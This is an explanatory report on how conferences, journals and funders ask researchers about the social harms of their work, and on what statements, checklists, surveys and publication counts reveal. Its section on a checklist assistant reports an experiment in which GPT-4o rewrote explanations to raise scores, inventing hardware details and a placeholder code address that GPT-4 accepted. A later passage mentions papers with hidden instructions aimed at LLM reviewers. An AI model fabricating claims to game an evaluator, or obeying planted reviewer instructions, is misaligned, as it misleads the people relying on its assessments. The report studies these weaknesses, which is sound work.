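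*AI Ethics Statements* covers all 1,898 papers in that year's proceedings. The statements averaged 169 words, and half had 138 words or fewer. The shortest was "Not applicable". The longest, in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3, had 4,337 words and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use. Some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on those questions.

To estimate how many authors effectively opted out, the researchers counted every statement of more than 60 words as a genuine attempt and sorted the 361 shorter ones by hand. They classed 185 papers, or 10 per cent, as opt-outs. These included 45 of the 74 short statements that were ambiguous, and a stricter or looser reading would have put the figure between 7 and 11 per cent. The 60-word rule is generous, since it counts a long paragraph that discusses only benefits as a genuine attempt.

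Opt-out rates varied mostly by subject. About 25 per cent of theory papers and 24 per cent of optimisation papers opted out, compared with 2 per cent of papers on applications and 1 per cent of those on social aspects of machine learning. Theory and optimisation made up 17 per cent of the papers but about 43 per cent of the opt-outs. We would expect this if authors followed the guidance honestly. Three-quarters of the theory papers included a statement of some kind, even though their authors could have opted out.

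Statement lengths in applied subjects are less reassuring. Statements averaged 265 words in health papers and 223 in language processing papers, excluding GPT-3, but only 166 in computer vision papers. Computer vision includes face recognition and surveillance, so many of its authors had plenty of potential harms to discuss. But others work on general image methods, and the average doesn't separate the two groups.

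*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) groups the contents of a sample of 300 statements by theme. Bias came up in 24 per cent of them, robustness and reliability in 21 per cent, privacy in 19 per cent, the environment and the difficulty of interpreting models in 10 per cent each, and effects on jobs in 6 per cent. Some authors left out negative effects, denied that there were any, or mentioned them only briefly.

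In a cruder count across the full set of statements, words similar to "positive" also outnumbered words similar to "negative", by an average of 4.6 to 3.6 per statement. The count misses benefits that an author describes without calling them good, such as a medical use, so the real imbalance may be larger.

Authors also interpreted NeurIPS's question differently. Some wrote about consequences for their own technical field, some considered only harms that were entirely new, and others discussed whether colleagues could reproduce the work. At least one paper covered only immediate effects, such as those within the next six months. The vagueness of the question may therefore explain poor answers as much as carelessness does.

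### Optional statements and who should deal with the harm

In 2021 NeurIPS let authors omit the impact statement and asked those who wrote one to concentrate on negative effects. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, searched that year's published papers and their appendices for phrases such as "societal impact". They found statements in 768 papers, or 32.9 per cent. In 2020, about 90 per cent had included some attempt at one.

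The phrase search may have missed discussions that used other words. The researchers read a dozen of the 1,566 papers without a match and found no missed discussion, but that is a small sample. If a fifth of those papers did discuss harm, a random dozen would contain none about 7 per cent of the time. Even then, only 46 per cent of all the papers would have a discussion. The drop is therefore real, but making the statement optional was not the only change. Any discussion of harm now counted towards the page limit. NeurIPS had added a page to make room for it, but authors could use that page for something else.

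The voluntary statements in the main text had a median length of 113 words, compared with 138 in 2020. Liu and colleagues randomly sampled 231 of the 768 statements (30 per cent) and sorted them using categories they had developed by reading a larger batch. A statement could fall into several categories.

| What the statement did | Number of 231 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Described benefits | 84 | 36% |
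| Warned about use outside the intended setting | 41 | 18% |
| Warned about malicious users | 33 | 14% |
| Proposed a way to reduce harm | 26 | 11% |
| Warned about biased or flawed inputs | 23 | 10% |
| Said that theoretical work has no social impact | 18 | 8% |
| Reported a step already taken to reduce harm | 5 | 2% |

Many authors saw the danger as coming from bad users, bad data or bad applications rather than from their own work, and left the remedy to someone else. Some told practitioners to take care, usually without explaining how. Others left the problem to future research or attributed it to the whole subfield. One paper on clustering, which sorts data into groups, said that clustering methods in general can raise fairness and privacy problems and that its authors expected to introduce no new ones. Another warned that people could use its algorithm to identify minorities and discriminate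 against them. Its authors wanted someone to make such uses impossible but did not say who or how.

Handing over responsibility is sometimes reasonable, since a hospital that installs a model knows more about its patients than the people who invented the method. But authors choose the data, control the release of code and write the warnings that accompany it, and few discussed these decisions. The argument about the subfield is harder to accept because every paper in a field can use it. If all of them do, nobody takes responsibility for a harmful line of research that advances in small steps.

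Ethics reviewers sometimes accepted the same argument. Liu and colleagues also read the 96 public ethics reviews from 2021, which covered 50 papers. In 14 of them, the reviewer treated the problem as part of a wider one in the field. Some reviewers gave this as a reason not to reject the paper, while others still wanted the authors to address it more fully. One reviewer thought it unfair to hold a single team responsible for using well-established datasets, which may be right, but excusing the team leaves the datasets in use.

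Reviewers recommended adding material in 64 reviews and removing something in only six. In 49 reviews they asked authors to identify or discuss a problem, and in 26 they asked for something closer to a remedy. Authors replied to 56 of the reviews and accepted at least some of the suggestions each time. They had an incentive to agree, because the conference had not yet decided on their papers. The sample also leaves out the reviews of 215 rejected papers. Those reviews are not public and may have been harsher.

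In a few replies, authors promised to change the research itself. After a single outside comment, one team agreed to replace Tiny Images, the withdrawn dataset, and explained that it had used those images only because an earlier paper had. The dataset apparently mattered little to the result.

### Optional and compulsory rules in AI music

Research on AI and music allows a comparison between conferences in the same year. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) began with the 2024 meeting of the International Society for Music Information Retrieval (ISMIR), which gave authors an optional extra page for ethics. Only 37 of 133 papers (28 per cent) used it. Of those, 29 (22 per cent of all papers) discussed possible harms, most often copyright infringement (13 papers) and the loss of musicians' jobs (8). Six of the other eight reported only that an ethics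 board had approved the study.

The International Conference on New Interfaces for Musical Expression (NIME) requires an ethics statement. Of 50 papers on AI from its 2024 and 2025 meetings, 49 had one. Most were a single paragraph that followed the wording of the instructions. The instructions mention funding, conflicts of interest, consent and animal welfare, but cover wider harm only by inviting authors to add anything else relevant. An author could answer properly by naming a funder and confirming that participants had consented. Including a statement, even a formulaic one, therefore doesn't show whether an author thought about social harm. Several authors discussed ethics elsewhere in their papers.

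Barnett and colleagues want audio conferences to require an extra page on ethics and to show authors good examples. NIME's experience suggests that such a rule would achieve little unless the conferences asked authors directly about harm to people outside the study.

The table compares the conferences. The shares measure different things, so small differences between them mean little.

| Conference | Rule | Papers | Share that responded |
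|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | Compulsory statement on benefits and harms | 1,898 | 90% wrote more than an opt-out |
| NeurIPS 2021 | Optional statement on harms | about 2,330 | 33% included one |
| ISMIR 2024 | Optional extra page on ethics | 133 | 28% used it; 22% discussed harms |
| NIME 2024 and 2025, AI papers | Compulsory statement, mainly on funding and consent | 50 | 98% included one |

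Barnett and colleagues also looked at 25 prominent papers on music generation, most of them from large technology companies or established academic groups. Thirteen had an ethics statement, and only two of those discussed copyright infringement, compared with 13 of the 29 at ISMIR. None of the 25 papers mentioned environmental damage. One team that had collected about 50,000 songs from Spotify argued in its statement that this was legal. Barnett and colleagues chose the papers themselves, so the figures are only suggestive. One explanation that fits them is that a public statement can be used as evidence against a company in a lawsuit, so authors with the most to disclose may have the most reason not to disclose it.

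### The checklists at EMNLP 2025

The organisers of EMNLP, a language-technology conference, published the checklists of papers accepted in 2025. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) collected 3,214 of these checklists. The main track supplied 1,809, and the other 1,405 came from Findings, a second track for papers with a narrower contribution or less thorough evaluation. Each checklist has 23 questions, and the researchers used software and a language model to extract all 73,922 answers. They found only three errors when they checked 71 papers by hand.

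The researchers report that 53 per cent of authors dismissed the potential risks of their work. They based this figure on authors' answers to one question, "Did you discuss any potential risks of your work?", and did not read the papers to check. "Dismissed" is too strong, because an author who answers "no" is admitting that the paper leaves out risks, not denying that there are any.

The 53 per cent probably includes "not applicable" answers, though Jinnath and Zhao don't say whether it does. They report 223 "no" answers in their main-track analysis. If that count is complete, only 12 per cent of main-track papers had a "no" answer, and most of the 53 per cent must have been "not applicable".

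The form makes "not applicable" the easiest answer. Authors who answer "yes" must point to a section of the paper, and those who answer "no" must explain why, but those who choose "not applicable" have to do neither. A conference that wanted to know why so many authors see no risk could start by asking them for a one-sentence explanation.

Some authors who answered "yes" when asked whether they had discussed risks pointed to a limitations section that covered only technical weaknesses. The share of papers that actually discuss risks could therefore be lower than the 47 per cent implied by the headline figure.

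The researchers also concluded that 44.9 per cent of main-track explanations for "no" answers, across the whole checklist, were poor or in bad faith. They judged this by length. Of 2,074 explanations, 213 were empty and 721 had one to ten words. But a short explanation can be good. An example explanation in the paper's appendix, "The artifacts are used with their original license", has eight words and would fail this test. Jinnath and Zhao acknowledge that counting words is a basic method. The empty boxes, about 10 per cent of the total, are better evidence of neglect.

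Authors left explanations blank most often on the risk question, where 17.1 per cent of the explanations for "no" were empty, compared with 3.1 per cent on the question about using AI assistants. Authors who had used an assistant without describing it in the paper could explain this easily, and often said that they had only corrected their grammar, whereas explaining why a paper does not discuss its risks takes more effort.

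Contradictory answers suggest carelessness more than gaming. The abstract gives their share as 6 per cent of checklists, but the body of the paper gives 15.5 per cent for the main track and 18.1 per cent for Findings. An author would answer "no" to a general question, such as whether the study used or created any data or software, and then "yes" to a follow-up question about documenting them. Authors gain nothing by doing this, and the submission form could prevent it by disabling the follow-up questions after a "no". The risk question doesn't depend on a general question, so we can infer little from contradictions elsewhere on the form about how honestly authors answered it.

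### Nothing to report, or nothing reported

How bad the EMNLP figure is depends on how many papers had a specific risk worth discussing. The next table shows what 53 per cent would mean if every paper without such a risk answered "no" or "not applicable" and every "yes" was accurate.

| Papers with no specific risk to report | Share of the other papers that left their risks out |
|---|---|
| 10% | 48% |
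| 30% | 33% |
| 50% | 6% |

The number of ticked boxes doesn't show how many papers left out a risk they should have discussed, because that depends on how many had nothing to report. If half had nothing to report, almost all the others did what the form asked, but if only a tenth had nothing to report, nearly half of the others left something out. To find out which is closer to the truth, someone would have to read a random sample of papers without seeing the answers on the form and judge whether each had a foreseeable risk. Each paper should preferably have two readers, since specialists at NeurIPS often disagreed in such judgments.

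Subject area is only a rough guide to potential harm, because some abstract work has fairly direct uses. A 2021 NeurIPS paper dealt with verification, which means proving mathematically how a neural network will behave. Its authors pointed out that verification exposes flaws, which helps people both repair a network and attack it. A reader who knew only that the paper was mathematical might have seen no need to ask about harm.

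In its 2025 rules, ICML tried to draw this line by type of risk rather than by subject. Authors had to make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly associated with their methods, data or application, but they did not have to cover comprehensively the speculative risks of general-purpose methods that others might apply in unforeseeable ways. This means that a researcher who writes a convergence proof does not have to invent a harm. It could also excuse researchers who build a powerful general-purpose model from discussing its worst uses, which are easy enough to imagine even though they are often hard to predict.

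ICML has also offered authors a stock sentence to use when they think their paper has no consequences they must highlight. No one seems to have published a count of the papers that use it, and a total would mean little, because some authors use the sentence honestly and others use it to evade the question.

Some life sciences journals ask authors to complete the MDAR (Materials Design Analysis Reporting) form, which has a free-text box on dual-use research of concern. The box covers regulatory status, so an author whose dangerous experiment falls outside the regulations can honestly leave it empty. Many blank boxes would therefore not be evidence that authors were gaming the form or that their research was safe.

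### Ticking "yes" throughout

Authors who believe that a form affects their chances of acceptance have a reason to give the answers they think reviewers want. In *Reproducibility in NLP*, Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023) analysed 10,405 checklists from four language-technology conferences in 2020 and 2021. Authors had to say whether they had reported details such as their code, computing equipment and data. The checklist had no question on harm, so the answers are evidence of how authors treat forms in general.

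Papers with more "yes" answers had higher acceptance rates. Careful researchers probably do better work and also report more of it, so this does not show that reviewers rewarded the answers themselves. Papers with "yes" in every box were an exception, with an acceptance rate about 7 percentage points below the average of 39.4 per cent. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of these authors ticked everything to get past a compulsory form. If so, it did not help them much, perhaps because reviewers were judging the papers and not the checklists.

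In all, 848 submissions (8.2 per cent) had the same answer in every box: 664 had "yes", 94 had "not applicable", one had "no", and 89 were left blank at the one conference that allowed it. Not all of these should be treated as bad faith. Many authors who marked only "not applicable" may have had no experiments to report, and in the track on linguistic theory and psycholinguistics, about a third of all answers were "not applicable". The papers with only "not applicable" had an acceptance rate about 3 percentage points above average, but 94 papers are too few to draw much from the difference.

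Paper quality could help show whether authors ticked the same box throughout because they were in a hurry or because the questions did not apply, without anyone having to read every paper. Hurried authors' papers should tend to be weaker in other respects too, while papers to which the questions did not apply should be about as good as any others. A conference that asks about harm could make the same comparison using technical scores within each subject area. This method would still miss an author who writes an excellent paper and conceals its dangers.

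Authors also tend to answer in their own favour. Magnusson and colleagues cite figures from NeurIPS 2019, where authors claimed to provide code for 38.8 per cent of submissions, but at least one reviewer confirmed this for only 27.7 per cent. Checking whether a paper has discussed its risks properly is much harder than following a link to code, so authors have more room to exaggerate.

### Fooling a checklist assistant

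In 2024, NeurIPS authors could have a language model check their checklist answers before submitting. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment. OpenAI's GPT-4 received each paper in full, along with the author's answer and explanation for each of 15 questions. It commented on each answer and marked it as satisfactory or in need of improvement. Reviewers never saw the results. Authors took part voluntarily and made 234 submissions to the assistant, with some papers submitted more than once.

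The assistant recommended improvements on between 8 and 13 of the 15 questions for every submission. Of the 63 people who completed surveys before and after using it, 70 per cent found it useful and 70 per cent planned to change something. But 52 survey responses described problems, of which 20 mentioned inaccuracy and 14 mentioned excessive strictness. In one case the model treated a study as having human participants because the paper discussed "interpretability".

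The model was least dependable on the question about following the NeurIPS code of ethics. The researchers ran the same papers through the model several times and compared the variation between runs with the variation between papers. On the 14 other questions, scores varied less from run to run than from paper to paper, as they should. On the ethics question, running the same paper again could change the score about as much as switching to another paper, so the score gives an author almost no information.

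The researchers then tested whether somebody could deceive the assistant. They told a second model, GPT-4o, to rewrite the authors' explanations to score better, without changing the papers. GPT-4o made three attempts, with feedback after each, and chose its best-scoring version for every question. The researchers resubmitted the chosen versions to check that the gains were not luck. Across the 234 submissions, average scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. Some of the rewritten explanations were false. GPT-4o described computer hardware that was not in the paper and gave a placeholder web address for code that the authors had not released, and GPT-4 gave these answers full marks.

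Both models are far behind current ones. With the full paper for comparison, a newer assistant would probably detect more invented details, but a newer model would also be better at writing plausible ones. Deception is especially easy on the harm questions because a smooth paragraph about possible misuse, unlike a false claim about hardware, contradicts nothing in the paper, even if the author has never thought about misuse.

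Jinnath and Zhao recommend a minimum word count for explanations, which might have worked when writing 50 words took some effort. Goldberg and colleagues cite an estimate that, by January 2024, authors had used a language model to significantly alter about 17.5 per cent of abstracts in computer science preprints. An author with such a tool can meet any word count in seconds, and the longer text would make superficial answers harder to spot. Requiring specific facts, such as who could misuse the team's model and what the team withheld for that reason, would be harder to satisfy with filler.

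In 2025, ICML found a handful of accepted papers with hidden instructions meant to make a language model write a favourable review. It called this scientific misconduct but kept the papers, because it discovered the instructions about a week before the conference. These authors wanted good reviews and were not trying to hide a danger, but the same trick could work on a model that a conference used to screen for harm.

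### Why text cannot show whether research changed

Two authors can write the same paragraph about surveillance. One may have considered the issue at the start of the project and given up a dataset of faces, while the other may have written about it only on the night of the deadline. Readers see only the paragraph, so they cannot tell whether the conference influenced either author.

Changing research to reduce its potential harm can make the harm statement shorter. A team that removes the most dangerous part of its method has less danger to describe. Studies that score statements by length or by the number of harms they mention would rank that team below one that kept the dangerous part and wrote a long, thoughtful account of the risk. When authors abandon a project because they were asked about harm, there is no statement to study.

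Reported remedies are ambiguous too. Of the five NeurIPS statements from 2021 that described a completed step, one concerned the energy needed to train large models. The remedy was a faster approximation algorithm. It saves energy, but researchers want faster algorithms for many other reasons, and this team might well have developed it anyway.

Authors sent 40 papers to the NeurIPS checklist assistant at least twice, and for 39 of them the second version of the checklist had at least one revised explanation. More than half of the revised explanations were at least twice as long as before. Three authors changed their answer on social impacts from "not applicable" to "yes". They may have added a discussion to the paper, or noticed one that was already there. Either is an improvement in reporting, but the checklists do not show whether anyone changed an experiment or held back a model. Of the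 35 survey responses that described planned changes, 14 mentioned a fuller explanation on the checklist itself, which was the most common change.

Timing limits what any of these exercises could achieve. Barnett and colleagues suggest collecting ethics statements a week before the paper deadline so that authors don't leave them until last. The statements might be better written, but by then the experiments are mostly finished. A funder or research group could ask the same questions at the start of a project and keep the answers, so that someone could later compare them with the paper.

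A conference could also run an experiment by sending a random half of its regular authors detailed questions about harm several months before the deadline, and asking the rest only when they submit. Researchers could then compare what the two groups studied, which data they used and what they released. Authors in the two groups would talk to each other, which would blur the comparison. Some would not submit a paper, so the researchers would have to follow up with them as well. Goldberg and colleagues call for randomised trials of their assistant for a similar reason, since the volunteers who revised their submissions might have done so without it.

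## Surveys and publication counts: did researchers change or avoid topics?

Researchers who abandoned a project because of a question about harm left no impact statement, but they may remember why they stopped. Several groups have therefore surveyed researchers and editors, and others have counted papers before and after a rule change. Most of those rules were laws or funding conditions, so we learn more from the counts about government than about editing.

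### What editors report

Editors of life-science journals worry about misuse, but few have experience dealing with it. In an online survey of 127 chief editors in 27 countries, 74.8 per cent agreed that editors have a responsibility to consider biosecurity risks. Only 11 had any experience of biosecurity review, and they agreed on little about how to handle particular cases.

The fact that none of the 127 editors had ever refused a paper on biosecurity grounds is weaker evidence than it looks, because 116 of them had no experience of such a review and so had little chance to refuse one. Even if one in five experienced editors had refused such a paper, a random sample of 11 would have about a 9 per cent chance of including none who had. Some editors also misunderstood the subject. According to *One Study, Two Paths*, one respondent to Resnik's survey of journals apparently thought that a dual-use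 policy meant using two different methods of peer review.

At a September 2025 meeting, WHO, publishers and editors discussed conflicting definitions of dual-use research, researchers' limited awareness of it, and the difficulty of assessing work that involves AI. Their conclusions included the need for better education and tighter management of sensitive data and code.

### Life scientists who changed their plans

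The National Research Council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) asked life scientists whether they had changed how they conducted or managed research because they were concerned that someone might deliberately misuse it for bioterrorism. The National Academies' *Results of the Survey* (2009) reports that the two organisations invited 10,000 AAAS members and received 1,570 completed questionnaires, a response rate of 15.7 per cent. Including people who did not finish the questionnaire, 1,744 answered this question, and 260 of them (15 per cent) had made at least one change.

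| Change (respondents could choose several) | Number of 1,744 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Limited conversations about the research | 156 | 9% |
| Decided against working with particular people | 72 | 4% |
| Dropped a project or experiment | 69 | 4% |
| Decided against seeking funding | 58 | 3% |
| Left a research area altogether | 49 | 3% |
| Modified a conference presentation | 40 | 2% |
| Modified a manuscript | 38 | 2% |
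| Decided against presenting at a conference | 31 | 2% |
| Decided against submitting a manuscript | 24 | 1% |

Most members of the committee that oversaw the survey had expected fewer changes. At a biosecurity forum in Budapest in 2008, 43 of 59 people also guessed too low, saying that fewer than ten American life scientists had made such changes. Among survey respondents who considered their own work dual-use, 38 per cent had made a change, compared with 11 per cent of the rest.

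The true share among all life scientists could be well below 15 per cent. It would be 2.6 per cent if nobody who did not answer the question had changed anything. People with an interest in the subject also seem to have been more likely to reply. A quarter of respondents said they had worked with select agents, the pathogens and toxins that US law regulates most strictly, but the committee estimated that fewer than a tenth of life scientists could legally be doing so at the time. Some of these respondents had probably worked with the agents before registration became compulsory, or did not know exactly what was on the list.

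Journals probably caused few of the changes. More than two-thirds of respondents did not know whether journals in their field had a policy on dual-use papers, and researchers are unlikely to abandon a study because of a policy they don't know about. Most of the changes also happened well before there was a manuscript.

Records from the American Society for Microbiology fit this picture. After its 11 journals began screening for dual-use research, editors handled more than 16,000 manuscripts. Authors modified four of them, and two more went unpublished because the society insisted on full methods and the authors would not supply them. People usually fear the reverse, that a screen will make authors withhold details. We cannot compare six manuscripts in 16,000 directly with the 62 answers about modified or unsubmitted manuscripts, because a scientist may write dozens of papers in a career and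 send them to many publishers. But both sources suggest that editors' screening rarely changes or stops a paper, and that some of these outcomes are the authors' own choice.

Some of the reported caution had harmful side effects. Deciding against particular collaborators was the second most common change, and the committee was disturbed that a few respondents expressed negative views of foreign scientists.

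The wording of a question also makes a large difference. The National Academies chapter cites a smaller survey by Fischer (2006), in which all 28 scientists who responded said they had eliminated at least one select-agent project in response to new security regulations. In the larger survey, only 24 per cent of those who had worked with select agents reported any change. Fischer asked people who were subject to the regulations how they had reacted to them, while the larger survey asked about changes made out of concern over misuse. A scientist who dropped an anthrax project because of the paperwork could therefore report it in Fischer's survey but not in the larger one.

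### Duties that scientists accept but seldom think about

A rule can only frighten researchers away from a topic if they connect it with their own work, and many biologists do not. Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025), in *Unmet Expectations*, surveyed people who manipulate DNA or RNA at one leading American university. They contacted 347 people in early 2022 and received 183 responses, a rate of 53 per cent. They analysed 127 of these, having removed people who rushed or failed an attention check. (The number matches that of the chief editors by coincidence.)

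Each person answered questions about only one kind of risk, to keep the questionnaire short. Of those asked about sharing results that others could misuse, 93 per cent at least slightly agreed that they had an unofficial responsibility to consider it. But only 4 of the 22 students, postdoctoral researchers and staff in this group considered it as often as they thought a typical colleague should. Their most common answer was "never or almost never". Professors did better, at 4 out of 6, though six people are too few to rely on.

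Few participants had received any training on the subject, and most thought career pressures discouraged scientists from considering it. They also expected a dangerous result to be more of a burden to deal with later in a project, rating the burden on a scale from 1 to 5 at 2.39 during design, 2.64 during data collection and 3.29 during writing and publication. These ratings support the 2017 National Academies committee's view that intervening early is likely to be more effective than intervening at publication. They are also a reason to expect reluctance, or a token response, from an author who first hears about misuse from a journal.

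In October 2024, 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers met for two days in Reno, Nevada, to discuss the new US policy on dual-use research, which the government rescinded in May 2025. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) reports that participants supported the policy's aims but found it ambiguous and costly to implement without extra funding. One said that people responsible for the policy "literally don't know how to apply this". Others expected two institutions to interpret the same text differently, and some worried that research would move to places with less regulation.

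The organisers chose participants from a variety of roles and institutions, not at random, so we cannot estimate how common these views are. The views do suggest that a vague rule could have an unintended chilling effect, because a cautious university may restrict more than the rule requires. The workshop did not establish how often this happens.

### Self-censorship among psychologists

Researchers who study human groups seem to worry more about their colleagues than about formal rules. For *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* (2024), Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues began with 41 interviews to find out which research conclusions psychologists considered taboo. In late 2021 they invited 4,603 professors at 133 leading universities to take a survey about ten of these conclusions, and 470 (10 per cent) answered at least some of it.

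For each conclusion, professors rated from 0 to 100 how reluctant they would feel to share their beliefs openly if the topic came up in a professional setting, such as a conference. Average reluctance ranged from 26, for the claim that demographic diversity often worsens performance at work, to 50, for the claim that sexual coercion evolved because it gave some men an advantage. On every topic, some professors felt no reluctance and others felt extreme reluctance.

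Professors who believed a taboo conclusion were generally more reluctant to discuss it. The exception was the claim that academia discriminates against Black people, which doubters were more reluctant to discuss. If people on one side of a question keep quiet, their colleagues may overestimate how much the field agrees, so an editor who asks a few prominent specialists whether a claim is respectable could get a misleading answer.

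The professors most feared being attacked on social media (an average of 64 out of 100), followed by ostracism (55). Career-damaging bias, which included bias in publishing, averaged 45, and dismissal averaged 18. Tenured professors, who are hard to dismiss, reported as much self-censorship as the rest. Withdrawing a harm-screening rule would therefore leave many of these fears in place.

Springer Nature's guidance cannot have caused these survey answers because it came out months later, in August 2022. Clark and colleagues could repeat the questions and compare the results, but any difference would be hard to attribute to the guidance because American politics has also changed since 2021. They also asked about speaking rather than research, and a professor might publish a finding but avoid discussing it in conversation, or talk freely about a topic but never study it.

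Few of the professors wanted journals to act on fears that a paper's conclusions could cause harm. On a 100-point scale of how legitimate a reason is for retracting a paper, they rated moral concern that its conclusions could harm vulnerable groups at 30, failure to obtain ethics approval at 80, and fraud at 99. They also had little desire to discourage research on any of the ten topics. The highest average was 23, for genetic explanations of racial differences in intelligence test scores.

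The sample closely resembled the whole population in age, gender, academic rank and politics, but Clark and colleagues warn that it was almost certainly not perfectly representative on a subject where people hide their views. The most fearful may have declined the survey, which would make self-censorship look rarer than it is, or those with a grievance may have been the most eager to reply.

Surveys of actual punishment depend less on what people imagine. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* cites a national survey in which between 4 and 11 per cent of US college faculty had been disciplined or threatened with discipline for their teaching or research. The figure does not separate teaching from research, and universities impose such discipline, not journals.

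### Machine-learning researchers before the rules

Many AI researchers accepted the idea of review before conferences introduced it. In September and October 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues asked 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML to take a survey, and 524 (17 per cent) completed at least part of it (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Of these, 20 per cent strongly agreed and 39 per cent somewhat agreed that machine-learning research institutions should practise pre-publication review.

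The survey question was about companies, universities and governments reviewing their own work, under a strong norm or policy of serious discussion about the ethics of publication. It did not propose letting outsiders refuse a paper, so people who agreed with it might have opposed the ethics reviews that NeurIPS began the next year. The answers are also seven years old, and many of today's AI researchers entered the field after the survey.

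In 2019, 84 per cent of researchers surveyed said authors must always share a high-level description of their method, but only 22 per cent said the same of the trained model. Few would therefore have objected in principle to a conference that asked authors to describe a risky method but restrict access to the model.

Of the same researchers, 58 per cent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, and 31 per cent said they would resign, or threaten to, if their organisation took up such work. People often overstate what they would sacrifice, but in 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against a military project, and the company did not renew the contract. If papers on weapons became rarer after a conference banned some of them, researchers' own objections could explain part of the decline.

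### Review as a condition of funding

Stanford University has tried asking about harm before research begins. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe the first year of its Ethics and Society Review. Researchers who apply to a large AI funding programme must submit a statement, usually a page or longer, describing their project's risks to society and what they will do about them. After the programme chooses the proposals it wants to fund, a panel from fields such as philosophy, medicine, sociology and computer science reads the statements. Researchers receive the money only once the process is complete.

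Early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely. The organisers responded by requiring them to state a general principle for reducing each risk and to show how they had built it into their design. The panel could still ask for more detail when a promise was vague. One team that wanted to measure stress at work recognised that oppressive employers might use its sensors for surveillance, and said it would take privacy seriously. The panel asked for specific features, and after a discussion the team promised to explain its privacy protections, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project.

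The panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked all six large projects and ten of the 35 smaller ones to respond to its concerns, and eventually supported all 41. Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the lead researchers of the smaller projects, and people from 23 of the 35 replied. Of those who replied, 58 per cent said the process had influenced their project's design. If it had influenced none of the 12 projects that did not reply, the share would fall to about 38 per cent.

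Interviews produced a lower figure, with only four of 16 researchers able to name a concrete change to their project. One had reorganised the whole study around privacy, and another had changed how the team worked with local experts. Six said it was too early to point to a change but expected one. Five reported no change, and one said the panel's concerns were about data that the team had already collected. Four in 16 is still well above the roughly 2 per cent of NeurIPS statements in 2021 that reported a step already taken, but the comparison favours Stanford because an interviewer can draw out changes that an author would leave out of a paper.

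Self-report could exaggerate the effect in other ways. "Influenced" can mean anything from a new research question to a reworded paragraph. People who have just received a grant have reason to speak well of a process run with their funder, even though the organisers used outside interviewers. A few participants had chosen the programme because of the review, so they may have been more thoughtful about ethics than their colleagues. No one recorded what the researchers had planned to do about harm before they heard of the process.

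The panel's own records are better evidence that it added something. Its members raised new ethical issues on 26 of the 35 smaller projects. Researchers had most often mentioned unrepresentative data, while panellists most often raised harm to particular groups. The researchers had therefore missed issues that colleagues from other fields considered important, though this does not prove that the research improved.

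One engineer's team spent two hours thinking up bad uses of its technology for its statement, because it did not want to embarrass itself in front of the panel. Another researcher complained of having to "poke holes in your own story" with little guidance. Several wanted examples or specific questions, such as whether a system discriminates on a protected characteristic. Nobody interviewed wanted a shorter statement, though nearly all said they had no time for a more burdensome process. Every survey respondent was willing to take part again, but 37 per cent of those whose proposals had passed without further discussion would do so only if required.

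Stanford's organisers planned to revisit the promises in the researchers' annual reports to the funder. To check the promises, someone could compare them with the original proposal and the finished paper, without asking the researchers how much they thought they had changed.

### Laws, money and the number of papers

Publication counts avoid the problem of flattering answers, but they are also affected by everything else that changes how much scientists publish. The best-known example concerns the PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the attacks of 2001. These laws tightened the rules on who could hold select agents, a class of dangerous microbes, and how they could hold them, but did not regulate what journals printed.

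Elizabeth Casman of Carnegie Mellon University and her colleagues compared papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after the laws. After the laws, more papers appeared each year, more people wrote them, and more newcomers joined the field. But funding rose much faster than output, so counting papers alone could hide harm done by the laws. Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* reports that the number of anthrax papers per million dollars fell from 17 to 3.

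The researchers used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium outside the select-agent rules, as a control. *Pathogen Security* gives the figures for it and for Ebola.

| Subject | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not covered by the laws) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Papers on *Klebsiella* also became about 50 per cent more expensive, so something besides the laws was raising costs. Allowing for that, the cost per paper rose about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola. Regulation may not account for all of this increase. A sudden rise in funding can also increase the cost per paper, because new laboratories buy equipment and hire people long before they publish, and funders who have already supported the best projects move on to weaker ones. *Klebsiella*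 research is a poor control for these effects unless its funding grew in the same way.

Accounts from scientists who stayed in the field make it plausible that the laws caused a good part of the increase. Some told Casman that paperwork had doubled the time their work took, and that they had spent research money on guards, cameras and walls. Lisa Hensley, a US Army virologist, told Grant that getting clearance for a high-security laboratory had taken her about a month in 1998 and now took new staff six to nine months.

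The evidence on whether regulation drove researchers away is mixed. Turnover among authors rose for the regulated microbes but not for *Klebsiella*. Some authors may have left because of regulation, but others may have been newcomers who arrived with the funding and published once. Casman told Grant that the laws had inhibited collaboration with foreign scientists. In her group's published results, however, joint papers with foreign authors became more common for Ebola and declined only for anthrax research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria.

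A later funding decision targeted particular experiments more directly. Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* reported that in October 2014 the US government paused funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. The pause lasted until 2017. Within days of its start, scientists told a federal advisory committee that it had halted important public health research, according to KBIA's *Scientists Fight For Superbug Research As U.S. Pauses Funding* (2014). These scientists knew what was happening in their laboratories, but they also wanted their funding restored, and their testimony contains no count of lost papers.

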